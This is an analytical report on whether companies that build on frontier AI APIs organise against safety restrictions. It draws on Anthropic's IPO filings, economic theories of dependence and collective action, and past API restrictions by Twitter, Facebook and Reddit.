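# Businesses built on frontier AI APIs as a political force against safety restrictions

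## Frontier model access and the businesses that depend on it

Many companies sell products that run on an AI model they did not train. A code editor or a contract checker, for example, sends its hardest work to a model owned by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and pays by the amount of text sent and received. It does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, are called labs. Companies whose products or operations run on those models are called downstream businesses.

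A safety restriction limits a model's release, use or abilities because of the harm the model could do. A legislature, a government department or the lab itself may impose it. Restrictions can cost downstream businesses money, and people who lose money to a policy often organise against it. Do downstream businesses organise against safety restrictions, and does their opposition change the outcome?

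Businesses built on frontier AI APIs could influence safety restrictions in three ways. They can lobby legislators and officials. They can shift public opinion, because they have customers and employees who would miss a tool they use every day. They can also influence the labs directly, because a lab that delays a capability, blocks it or limits it to some users forgoes revenue and may lose customers to a rival.

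All of this depends on how much a business stands to lose. The published figures mostly record how much businesses spend on models instead, which is sometimes a misleading guide to their potential losses.

### From the chip to the user

When a programmer asks Cursor, a code editor with AI features, to fix a bug, Cursor collects the relevant files, adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model, which the programmer can choose from a menu of several labs' models. If the programmer chooses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Claude returns an edit or a request to run a test. Cursor runs the test and sends back the result, and the exchange continues until the bug is fixed or the programmer stops. A single bug can take many calls to the model, and the programmer deals only with Cursor.

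Anthropic trained Claude, but cloud companies own the data centers and processors it runs on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Some of those companies also sell Claude. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud infrastructure, while Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers through a service called Bedrock. A business can therefore buy Claude directly from Anthropic or add it to its existing bill from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

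Programmers pay Cursor, and Cursor pays AI labs for tokens, the word fragments in which labs measure text. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile from late 2026, lists prices per million tokens of $2 for input and $10 for output on Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 on Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 on Fable 5.1. A bug fix that takes two million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $4.50 on Sonnet, $9 on Opus and $22.50 on Fable, before any discount. A business that charges its users a flat monthly fee absorbs the difference, so it has a reason to route easy work to cheaper models even before any safety restriction appears.

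Cloud companies take a cut when they sell access to a lab's models. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays Reuters' figures from a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus: Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it using their own models, so their interests in a restriction are mixed. A reseller loses its cut when a model is withdrawn, but it can quickly sell the same customer another lab's model.

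### Use and dependence

Dependence is the profit a business would lose if access were cut, after it has made its best available switch. In symbols:

D = P − max(P₀, P₁ − S₁, P₂ − S₂, …)

Here P is the firm's profit with its present access, and P₀ is its profit if it drops whatever the model did. P₁ and P₂ are its profits with alternative models, and S₁ and S₂ are the switching costs, the money it spends or loses moving to each. D is the profit the firm still loses after taking the best of these options.

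A company that can quickly switch models may spend heavily on an API but depend on it little. For example, two hypothetical firms each pay $10 million a year for the same API and earn $5 million in profit. The first summarises contracts, and a rival model would do the job nearly as well. Switching would reduce its profit to $4.9 million and cost $50,000 in testing and rewritten instructions, so its dependence, measured as lost profit plus switching costs, is $150,000. The second firm finds security holes in its clients' software, and no other model on sale is good enough to keep most of those clients. Its best alternative would reduce its profit to $1 million and cost $500,000 to adopt, so its dependence is $4.5 million, thirty times that of the first firm.

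Some firms have switched model providers. After Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with Spellbook, a contract-review company, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor, a coding assistant, went further and built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's permission. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) points out that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, both let users choose among several labs' models, but adds that replacing every model brings migration costs.

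Contracts rarely keep customers from leaving a model provider. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending, but the effect so far is modest. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September 2026, less than the company earned in the preceding quarter alone. Even customers who are free to leave may find switching slow. A hospital, for example, may need months to check a new model against its records system.

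Outside observers disagree about how likely Anthropic's large business customers are to stay. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* takes the concentration of revenue among large companies as evidence of "pricing power and genuine stickiness". Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, says in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating". Futurum's inference seems too quick, because large bills show that customers find the model worth its price but not how much better it is than the next-best model. Anthropic's 2026 price cuts, which the company estimated lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, fit Rogers' view better, though cheaper computing could also explain part of the cuts.

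The breadth of a restriction matters as much as the firm's own flexibility. If one lab's model is withdrawn, Cursor can send its users to another lab's. A rule that withdrew every frontier model at once would remove most terms from the bracket in the formula, leaving older models, any open-weight models that remained legal, and the option of dropping the feature. A firm can therefore depend heavily on frontier models in general while depending very little on Anthropic. If downstream businesses ever act as a constituency, meaning a group that shares a stake in a policy and acts on it politically, they would probably do so in response to broad restrictions.

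### How large the group is

The best figures come from Anthropic, because US law required it to file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. In November it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq exchange, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

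Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Over the twelve months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. According to Sacra's reading of the amended filing, the customers above $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over those twelve months, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer therefore brought in about $2.2 million over the year, and the average small one about $230.

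Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026. Anthropic names its reliance on a few large customers among the risks to its business. A quarter of the $33.2 billion in revenue for those nine months is an average of roughly $1.7 billion per customer. In 2025, two customers supplied 12% each, but the draft prospectus did not name them. 程 notes that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed this. By 2026, no single customer exceeded 10%.

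The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from businesses is less clear than press accounts suggest. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year and subscriptions the rest. Kahn attributes the whole 80% to enterprise customers. But an independent programmer can also pay by the token, and a company can buy subscriptions for its staff, so the split between usage fees and subscriptions only roughly matches the split between businesses and individuals. Anthropic also counts the full price of a sale through Amazon or Google as its own revenue, including the cloud company's cut. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's figures by billions of dollars, according to the Reuters reporting that 龙 summarises.

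A customer list is also a flawed measure of political weight because it omits indirect users. It counts Cursor once but leaves out the companies whose programmers work in Cursor, though a loss of access would affect them too. The list also mixes firms that sell a product built on Claude with firms that use Claude internally. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Losing access would be inconvenient and perhaps expensive for Deloitte, but it would still have a business, while a startup whose only product is a layer of software around one model might not.

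Anthropic has concentrated on business sales while OpenAI is strongest among consumers, so Anthropic's customers cannot represent the whole industry. Axios, citing data from the payments company Ramp, reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers only in April 2026. Many firms buy from both, so adding the two customer lists would count them twice.

A lab's accounts don't show what share of a downstream company's costs goes to model fees. A $1 million bill could be half of a startup's spending or a negligible part of a bank's. The evidence in circulation is anecdotal, such as an AI consultant's account to Axios of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Even a good survey of cost shares would only partly measure how much firms depend on models. A high share makes a firm sensitive to price, but a firm that spends 1% of its budget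 on a model could still be unable to sell anything without it.

### Five kinds of safety restriction

Safety restrictions such as safeguards, vetting and supply orders can interrupt a downstream business directly. A delayed release or a legal duty on the lab usually affects the business indirectly, through a missing improvement, a higher price or a new contract clause.

| Restriction | Who it touches first | What a downstream business notices |
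|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that blocks requests | Anyone whose request triggers it | A task fails or a weaker model answers |
| Vetting of users | Firms that want the blocked capability | An application, a wait, perhaps a rejection |
| Delayed or limited release | The lab, and customers waiting for the model | Existing products run as before |
| Government order to stop supply | The lab and every customer the order covers | The model stops responding |
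| Legal duty on the lab | The lab's staff and budget | Often nothing, sometimes new terms or prices |

Safeguards evaluate requests one at a time. If a Cursor user asks for help attacking a login page, the model or a filter around it may refuse. If the user owns the page and wants to test it, this is a false refusal, and Cursor receives the complaint. Every customer's requests pass through the same filter, but false refusals mostly affect businesses whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous, such as security firms and biology companies. A company that sells contract-checking software rarely encounters them.

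Vetting narrows the group further. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programs for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. Spellbook, which makes legal software, has no reason to apply to these programs, but a security company outside them has to compete with those inside.

Delaying a model's release does not break any existing product. By the definition above, businesses do not depend on an unreleased model, because they have no access to lose. A business can still lose profit it had hoped for, but it would have to base its complaint on a product that does not yet exist, and it may not know what the lab is holding back. The grievance becomes concrete when the lab releases the model to some customers, including a competitor, but not to that business.

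A government order to stop supply is the bluntest of the five, because it can remove a model from products already in use, as happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. How much this costs each firm depends on which alternatives stay on sale and how quickly the firm can switch to them.

Most AI safety legislation consists of legal duties on labs, which affect downstream businesses least directly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give certain users documentation about them. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also run evaluations and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The documentation, if anything, benefits companies that build on the model. The burden of regulation can still reach these companies, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes one way this could happen. It studies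 companies that modify a lab's model through further training (fine-tuning) or by building tools and instructions around it (scaffolding), since these changes can add dangerous abilities or remove safety features. Cursor arguably fits this definition because of its scaffolding, while a law firm that uses Claude unmodified does not.

The paper weighs three responses for the EU and the UK: put duties on the modifiers themselves, make labs guard against risky modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. It favours guidance now, some duties on labs whenever legislators regulate them, and direct rules for modifiers only if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Williams and colleagues concede that the duties on labs could backfire by making labs overly restrictive. A lab that is responsible for its customers' modifications has a reason to forbid more of them, which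 would affect businesses that depend on fine-tuning even if the law didn't regulate them directly. Most of these companies are unlikely to face direct legal duties. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few downstream developers to fall under the Act's rules for model providers.

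## What economic theory predicts about dependent firms

A downstream business that stands to lose money from a safety restriction can fight it, switch to another model, negotiate privately with the lab, or wait for others to fight it. Economists and political scientists have studied these choices in other industries, from printing presses to taxi apps. Most of their work suggests that dependent firms will organise less opposition than their total losses would imply, and some of it identifies reasons for these firms to support safety rules.

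### Hold-up

When a firm makes an investment that would be worth much less with any other partner, its current partner can later demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers the $1,500 running cost and the $4,000 needed to recover the purchase price. Once the press is installed, the next-best publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. The original publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and cut its offer to just above $3,500, which takes almost $2,000 a day from the owner.

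The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses that day's sales, so the owner can allege a breakdown and ask for more money. This is hard to prove in court, and even a clearly illegal stoppage gives the owner leverage until the case is resolved. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can plan ahead and print anywhere in the country, generally do not.

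A downstream business is in roughly the same position as the newspaper. Its engineers write instructions, tests and tools around the way one model behaves, and some of that work would lose its value if the business switched models. D, the measure of dependence introduced earlier, is also the most a lab could extract from a customer by raising its price. The hypothetical security firm, with a dependence of $4.5 million, would pay up to that much extra over the year rather than leave, while the contract-summarising firm would leave once the increase passed $150,000.

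Hold-up can occur without a monopoly, because a firm may choose among many suppliers before it invests but have only one practical supplier afterwards. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) therefore focuses on how two parties govern their relationship after they sign a contract. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Williamson contrasts this approach with theories that try to get everyone's incentives right in the contract itself.

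A safety restriction is usually not hold-up, since a lab that blocks a capability gives up revenue. But customers may be unable to tell whether a lab withdrew a feature because it was dangerous or to clear the way for its own product, just as the newspaper can't tell a real breakdown from an invented one. Customers who already fear hold-up will probably distrust a safety explanation, particularly from a lab that competes with them.

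Dependent firms protect themselves by buying the supplier, signing a long contract, or relying on the supplier's wish to keep their future business. They also pay for backups that would otherwise be wasteful, and avoid investments that tie them to one partner. Cursor's decision to build its own model looks like a partial case of buying the supplier. Klein and colleagues also cite an argument by the economist Victor Goldberg that some regulation protects a customer's "right to be served". On that view, a dependent firm might ask the government to regulate its supplier more.

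### How a lab can create lock-in

A lab partly controls its customers' switching costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how these costs build up over two periods. In the first, one lab sells the only foundation model. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much documentation, tooling and access to the model's internals it provides. A downstream business then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model for its users. In the second period, a rival lab enters with a low-priced model, and the business chooses between the two.

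Working with the first lab's model teaches the business how that model behaves, so adapting it again becomes cheaper. Openness also makes adaptation cheaper, but it helps the rival too, because the business can reuse published tools and test procedures with the rival's model. In the second period both labs charge the low fee, and the business stays with the first lab only if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is the effort the business put into adaptation in the first period, k is how strongly the resulting experience lowers its later costs on the same model, and η₁ is the first lab's openness in the first period.

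The lab's best strategy depends on k. If experience counts for little, the lab charges the high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the customer will leave. If experience counts for somewhat more, the lab keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt. If k is higher still, the lab cuts the fee. The business then uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay, so the lab can be more open again. A lab can therefore use a low price to create dependence. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 would fit this strategy, although ordinary competition would produce them too.

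In this model, a rule meant to free dependent firms can hurt them. If a government requires full openness, the lab can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee. In Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, where k is 0.25, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The business gains in the second period because it can move to the rival more easily, but its profit over both periods falls from 40.5 to 35.5. At a lower k, where the lab would have charged the high fee anyway, the same rule makes the business better off.

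These results rest on strong assumptions. The two labs' models are equally capable, the rival is certain to arrive, and the business considers only its current profit when deciding how much to invest. In the basic version, none of the business's experience carries over to the rival's model. When Xu and colleagues let some of it carry over, the harm from the openness rule can disappear. Equal capability is probably the least realistic assumption for frontier models, so the results have little bearing on a security firm with no good substitute for its current AI model.

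### Exit and voice

A customer who dislikes a supplier's new terms can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, so customers with a good alternative tend to leave. Those who care most about quality often leave first, though they would have complained the loudest. Hirschman noted that a lazy monopolist may welcome a little competition because it takes away the most troublesome customers. But a supplier is more likely to heed a complaint if it believes the customer could leave. Voice should therefore be strongest where leaving is difficult but still possible.

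Spellbook's shift of spending from Anthropic to OpenAI was an example of exit. Switching labs protects a firm from one lab's decision but offers little protection from a law that covers every lab, so such a law gives firms more reason to complain to legislators.

The most similar group that researchers have studied is probably the sellers, app developers and video makers who earn their living on large online platforms. *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs* (Cutolo and Kenney, 2021) analyses their position using the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that one party has power over another to the extent that it controls something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. Platform contracts usually let the owner change the terms with little or no notice. Even Spotify found it nearly impossible to get better terms from Apple's app store.

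Platform sellers sometimes organise. In November 2018 AbeBooks, an online book marketplace owned by Amazon, banned antiquarian booksellers in countries where it found the banking arrangements unacceptable. Hundreds of other booksellers removed their listings in solidarity, and AbeBooks backed down. Cutolo and Kenney point out that these sellers had other places to sell and a strong shared identity. They could leave for a while without ruining themselves, which gave them an advantage over a group of German YouTubers who formed an organisation called FairTube in 2019 with the backing of IG Metall, Germany's largest union. Google agreed to discuss some of the YouTubers' concerns but refused to negotiate over pay.

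The comparison with AI is imperfect because a lab that sells API access doesn't stand between its customers and their users. A platform keeps the buyers when a seller leaves, whereas Cursor would still have its users if it dropped Claude. API customers should therefore find it easier to leave than Amazon sellers do, and protest less. Two of the risks that Cutolo and Kenney describe also apply to AI, since a lab can change its terms and enter its customers' line of business.

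### Why 200 firms may stay silent

Suppose a restriction costs each of 200 firms $200,000, or $40 million in total, and a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of reversing it by 10 percentage points. Together, the firms would expect to gain $4 million, twice the cost of the campaign. But each firm would expect to gain only $20,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone.

The difficulty remains even if the 200 firms split the bill. Each would pay $10,000, half its expected gain, so every firm would be better off if all of them paid. But a firm that refuses to pay shrinks the campaign by only one two-hundredth. If the campaign's effect shrinks in proportion, refusing saves the firm $10,000 and lowers its expected gain by only about $100, so each firm has a financial incentive not to pay.

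Firms that depend on frontier AI APIs may struggle to organize against a safety restriction, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Reversing the restriction would help every firm in the group, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The problem usually gets worse as the group grows, because each firm's share of the benefit shrinks.

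Switching weakens the case for a campaign further. If each firm can spend $50,000 on moving to another model and recover $150,000 of its loss, its net loss halves to $100,000. The group then has $20 million at stake, and the $2 million campaign has an expected gain of $2 million, so it only breaks even. That assumes the reversal arrives before the firms pay for the move. If it arrives afterward, each firm gets back only the $50,000 that switching did not recover, and the campaign's expected gain falls to $1 million. Firms that can switch should therefore protest before they pay for the move, if they protest at all.

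Olson's argument also implies that a lack of organised opposition cannot show that the firms have little to lose. In the example, $40 million of losses lead to no lobbying, so the number of lobbying reports would be the same if the restriction cost nobody anything.

In the example, however, a single firm that stood to lose more than $20 million would pay for the whole campaign, and the other 199 would benefit for free. Some of the roughly 250 customers that each pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year could have that much at stake. But a customer of that size can instead ask the lab for an exemption, early access or a discount, which costs less than changing a law and doesn't help its competitors.

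### Who pays for the campaign

Investors hold stakes in many firms, so they capture more of the shared benefit. A fund that owned a tenth of each of the 200 firms would bear $4 million of the loss and expect to gain $400,000 from the campaign. That is twenty times what any one firm expects, but only a fifth of the campaign's cost. Such a fund would not finance a long campaign without help, but it would pay for something cheap, such as the open letter that Y Combinator, a startup investor, organised against a Californian AI safety bill.

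Trade associations get around the problem by selling their members things that outsiders cannot have, such as legal advice or introductions to officials. Olson argued that their lobbying is largely a by-product of these sales. A small software company might join for the contract templates and end up supporting a position on AI safety that it has never considered. If cloud companies and labs pay most of the dues, the association's position may be closer to theirs than to the small company's.

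The lab that supplies the API may have the strongest motive. If the restriction in the example cost the lab more than $20 million in profit, the lab would gain by paying for the entire campaign. It already has a way to reach every customer.

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, describe how technology platforms use this advantage. Politicians hesitate to regulate a service that voters use every day, so a large platform benefits from its users' support even when nobody organises them, and it can also organise them itself. When American cities proposed rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a tab to its app that let passengers send an objection to the city government at the push of a button. This made protesting nearly effortless and let Uber control the message. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California* mentions that Google similarly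 used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news.

The alliance between platforms and their users can break down. Danish taxi companies and unions presented Uber as a threat to the taxes that pay for the welfare state, and a union's satirical videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that people who see themselves as citizens judge a company differently from those who see themselves as its customers. Revelations that platforms mishandle users' data can have a similar effect, because they set the company's interests against those of its users.

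A company's political influence also depends on where its users vote and who makes the decision. Uber's passengers mostly vote in the city where they ride, but Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which helps explain why many mayors have regulated Airbnb more heavily. Independent regulators are harder to sway than elected politicians. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India, but the telecoms regulator complained that the company was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the service in 2016.

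The consumer alliance is probably weaker for a lab's API business than for Uber. Anthropic cannot show a protest button to a programmer who uses Claude through Cursor. A lab can mobilise users much more easily through a chatbot it runs itself. Safety arguments also tend to address people as citizens rather than consumers, as the Danish campaign did. If the lab imposed the restriction itself, it has no reason to campaign against it, so its customers lose their richest potential organiser.

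### Where the duty falls

So far every firm in the argument has wanted the restriction gone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show why that need not be so when a rule requires a minimum level of safety. In their model a lab first brings a general-purpose model to safety level β₀. A downstream business then adapts it and raises the finished product's safety to β₁. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The lab takes a share δ of the revenue, which the two sides agree on beforehand. Their payoffs are:

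Lab: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream business: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as each side does more. If either side refuses to take part, both get nothing. Before either side acts, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for the lab, the business, or both.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two sides split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

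| Rule | Lab's safety level | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Business's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Business must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Lab must reach 0.5, business must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Suppose a rule requires the business to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, when the product would reach 0.50 without any rule. The lab knows that the business must deliver 0.49 whatever the lab does, so the lab stops spending on safety. The product becomes slightly less safe, the lab earns more, and the business loses almost everything. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule of this kind exists for every revenue split in which both the lab and the business get a share.

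Requiring both the lab and the business to invest in safety doubles the product's safety and leaves both better off than having no rule. Promising each other to do more would not achieve this, because once the lab has invested, the business earns more by raising safety to 0.75 than to 1. The lab can foresee this, so it invests less. A law makes both promises binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

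The business does best when only the lab has a duty, because it then sells a safer product that the lab has paid to improve. The lab does worse than it would with no rule, so the two would lobby on opposite sides. The table holds the revenue split fixed, but in the full model the two sides bargain after the regulator announces the rule, so a lab with a strong position could demand a larger share and take back some of the business's gain.

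The result depends heavily on customers paying for safety. That is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but less so for protection against a catastrophic misuse that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. If safety earned nothing and didn't lower the cost of building the product, a minimum standard would only add costs, and both sides would oppose it. The model also has no rule that takes a product off the market, so it describes legal duties better than withdrawals. Laufer and colleagues also test a version with performance as a second quality. Across 49,686 simulated games, they again find weak rules that backfire and joint duties that benefit both sides.

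### Rules that dependent firms might support

If the law makes the lab liable when an AI product causes harm, a small company can sell its product without insuring against faults in a model it did not train and cannot inspect. The company may therefore support a strict rule for labs while opposing a milder one for itself. The benefit could shrink if labs respond by raising prices or tightening terms, a risk that Williams and colleagues raised about duties on labs.

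Competition from their suppliers gives dependent firms another reason to favour regulation. Cutolo and Kenney describe how Amazon studied the sales of independent merchants and then entered their most profitable markets. Small Indian retailers persuaded their government to make it harder for Amazon and Walmart-owned Flipkart to both run a marketplace and sell on it. A legal-software company that competes with its own model supplier might welcome similar limits on labs. It might also more readily accept a safety restriction that applied equally to the lab's own products.

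Restrictions can also divide downstream businesses. A security company that has passed a lab's vetting has little reason to campaign for open access, which would help its competitors. A business that already runs on a cheaper, less capable model may be glad if its rivals lose access to a better one. Counting every API customer as an opponent of safety rules would therefore overstate the opposition.

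### Predictions

If these theories describe the AI industry well, the evidence should show several patterns:

- Firms with a good substitute mostly switch. Public protest comes mainly from firms without one, and it is stronger against rules that cover every lab than against one lab's decision. If easily switched firms campaign just as hard, something other than dependence is driving them, such as ideology or pressure from an investor.
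- Protest is strongest soon after firms learn of a restriction and fades as they pay to switch, even if the restriction stays in force.
- Investors, trade associations and labs start and finance most campaigns. Individual startups sign letters but rarely pay for sustained lobbying, and the largest customers negotiate privately.
- Labs and their customers lobby together against government orders that cut off supply. When a lab imposes the restriction, customers complain to the lab instead, and few of the complaints turn into political campaigns.
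- Downstream businesses are more favourable to duties and liability that fall on labs than to duties that fall on themselves. Support for rules on labs is highest among firms that compete with their supplier.
- Ordinary users protest mainly when a lab can reach them directly and the dispute is about losing a service. They are harder to mobilise once the public argument turns to danger, and they have less influence over courts and independent regulators than over elected politicians.

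## How developers responded when platforms changed their APIs

Software companies depended on other companies' APIs long before anyone sold access to a language model. The owners of those APIs have cut off categories of apps, raised prices and closed access to data, sometimes to protect the public but more often to protect their own business. Developers protested several of these changes, but no protest clearly forced a platform to reverse a change for everyone. A few won exemptions for small groups. In other cases, developers switched suppliers, found workarounds or shut down.

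### Twitter and its third-party apps

In Twitter's early years, many people read and posted tweets through clients, which were apps that other companies built on Twitter's API, such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific. Twitter (2012) announced on August 16 that a client would need its permission to serve more than 100,000 users. Clients already above that number could grow to twice their current size before needing permission. Developers would have six months to move to the new version of the API once it came out.

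Twitter said it wanted to give users a consistent experience, and it had warned developers almost eighteen months earlier not to build apps that copied its own. It still welcomed other kinds of software, such as analytics for businesses. In the same announcement, Twitter required every app to identify itself when it requested data, partly to prevent malicious use. Bundling this security measure with a limit on competitors made it harder for developers to accept the security measure while opposing the limit.

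Developers reacted with "anger and disgust", according to eWeek, and one critic advised them to move to a less restrictive platform. Red Sweater's *Twitter's Token Rush* (2012) pointed out that the cap made permission to connect a user's account scarce and likely to rise in value. In September, citing feedback, Twitter explained that the cap applied only to a small set of clients that replicated its core product, according to The Next Web's *Twitter releases API V1.1* (2012). This reassured the makers of other apps, but the clients Twitter was trying to contain were still subject to the cap.

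Twitter was much blunter in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought it. On January 12, users began noticing that popular third-party clients no longer worked. Five days later, the company said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules" but did not name one. Roughly a week after the blocking began, it then added a ban on substitute apps to its developer agreement, as Silicon Republic's *Twitter bans third-party apps in new developer rules* (2023) reports. The claim that the rule was old was hard to believe, because Twitterrific existed before Twitter had its own iPhone app, as Engadget's *Twitter's new developer terms ban third-party clients* (2023) notes.

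Twitterrific's makers discontinued the app and withdrew it from Apple's stores, according to iMore's *Twitter officially bans third-party clients like Tweetbot*. Smaller clients lost access later that month. Tsai (2023) quotes an estimate by Amir Shevat, a former head of product for Twitter's developer platform, that third-party apps had historically carried about 17% of engagement. Twitter still made no concessions. The developers could move their code to another social network but not the tweets their users wanted to read, so threatening to leave probably gave them little leverage.

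### Facebook's restrictions on personal data

Facebook's restrictions are the closest older precedent for an AI safety restriction, because the company said they were meant to protect users. In Facebook's early years, an app could collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. The change came too late to stop Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from obtaining data on tens of millions of people through a personality quiz. When the scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook promised to re-examine everything apps could access.

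On April 4, Schroepfer (2018) announced nine restrictions in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. That same day, calendar and ticketing apps lost a permission they had used to read people's events, including private ones. The apps had a legitimate use for the data, but an event also contains information about people who never agreed to share it with the app. Mark Zuckerberg accepted a similar loss of legitimate uses when Facebook closed an API for its groups. In remarks that AdExchanger published, he granted that using a group through an outside app was "not unreasonable", but thought that too many apps would have gained access to other people's content.

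Existing apps also had to pass a new review by August 1, and Facebook (2018) warned that the review could take several weeks. In July, *A Platform Update* (Archibong, 2018) announced further restrictions and the same-day retirement of a testing tool. Facebook gave more notice the following year. On April 25, 2019, *API Updates and Important Changes* (O'Neil, 2019) listed APIs that existing apps would lose on July 30 and said that Facebook might no longer permit apps with little utility, such as personality quizzes.

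Apps that passed the review could regain access, but Facebook kept tightening its rules for more than a year. Its notices list the APIs it closed but not the businesses that failed as a result, so the harm to developers is unclear. Any developer who objected would have been asking for more access to personal data during a privacy scandal, which probably discouraged public protest. A lab that restricts a model after a widely reported disaster might also face less protest from developers.

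The comparison is imperfect, however, because Facebook earned its money from advertising and lost little direct revenue when it cut off an app, whereas an AI lab loses sales when it blocks requests.

### Reddit's prices and the moderators' blackout

In 2023 Reddit introduced an API charge that was too high for some of the most popular apps that used it. Heavy users had to pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, calculated that 50 million requests would cost $12,000. *Reddit to Charge for API* (Tsai, 2023) quotes his comparison with the image host Imgur, which charged $166 for the same number. At Apollo's level of use, Reddit's API would cost about $20 million a year.

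A Reddit spokesman said the company "needs to be fairly paid" for supporting heavily used apps, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Reddit on New Pricing Plan*. On June 1, Selig (2023) emailed Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, proposing a compromise that would keep the price close to what Reddit wanted. No deal followed, and the developers of Apollo and another client, Reddit Is Fun, announced that the apps would close at the end of the month.

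The developers were allied with Reddit's volunteer moderators, who had more leverage than they did. The moderators run the site's forums, and many used these apps to do it. In June they locked about 7,000 subreddits, most for 48 hours, according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*. Reddit needed their unpaid work and could not sell advertising on discussions nobody could open. An AI lab's customers can withhold their payments, but they don't have leverage quite like this.

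Reddit kept its API price but exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, including RedReader and Dystopia, and promised that moderation tools would stay free. Reddit said 98% of apps would pay nothing, according to Fortune (2023), though TechTarget attributes a figure of 90% to a post by Huffman. The timing suggests that the blackout did not win the accessibility exemption, because Reddit had already announced the exemption when Platformer described the locked forums. Earlier criticism is a more likely cause, and Platformer remarked that Reddit seemed not to have thought about blind users before it announced the fees.

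### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

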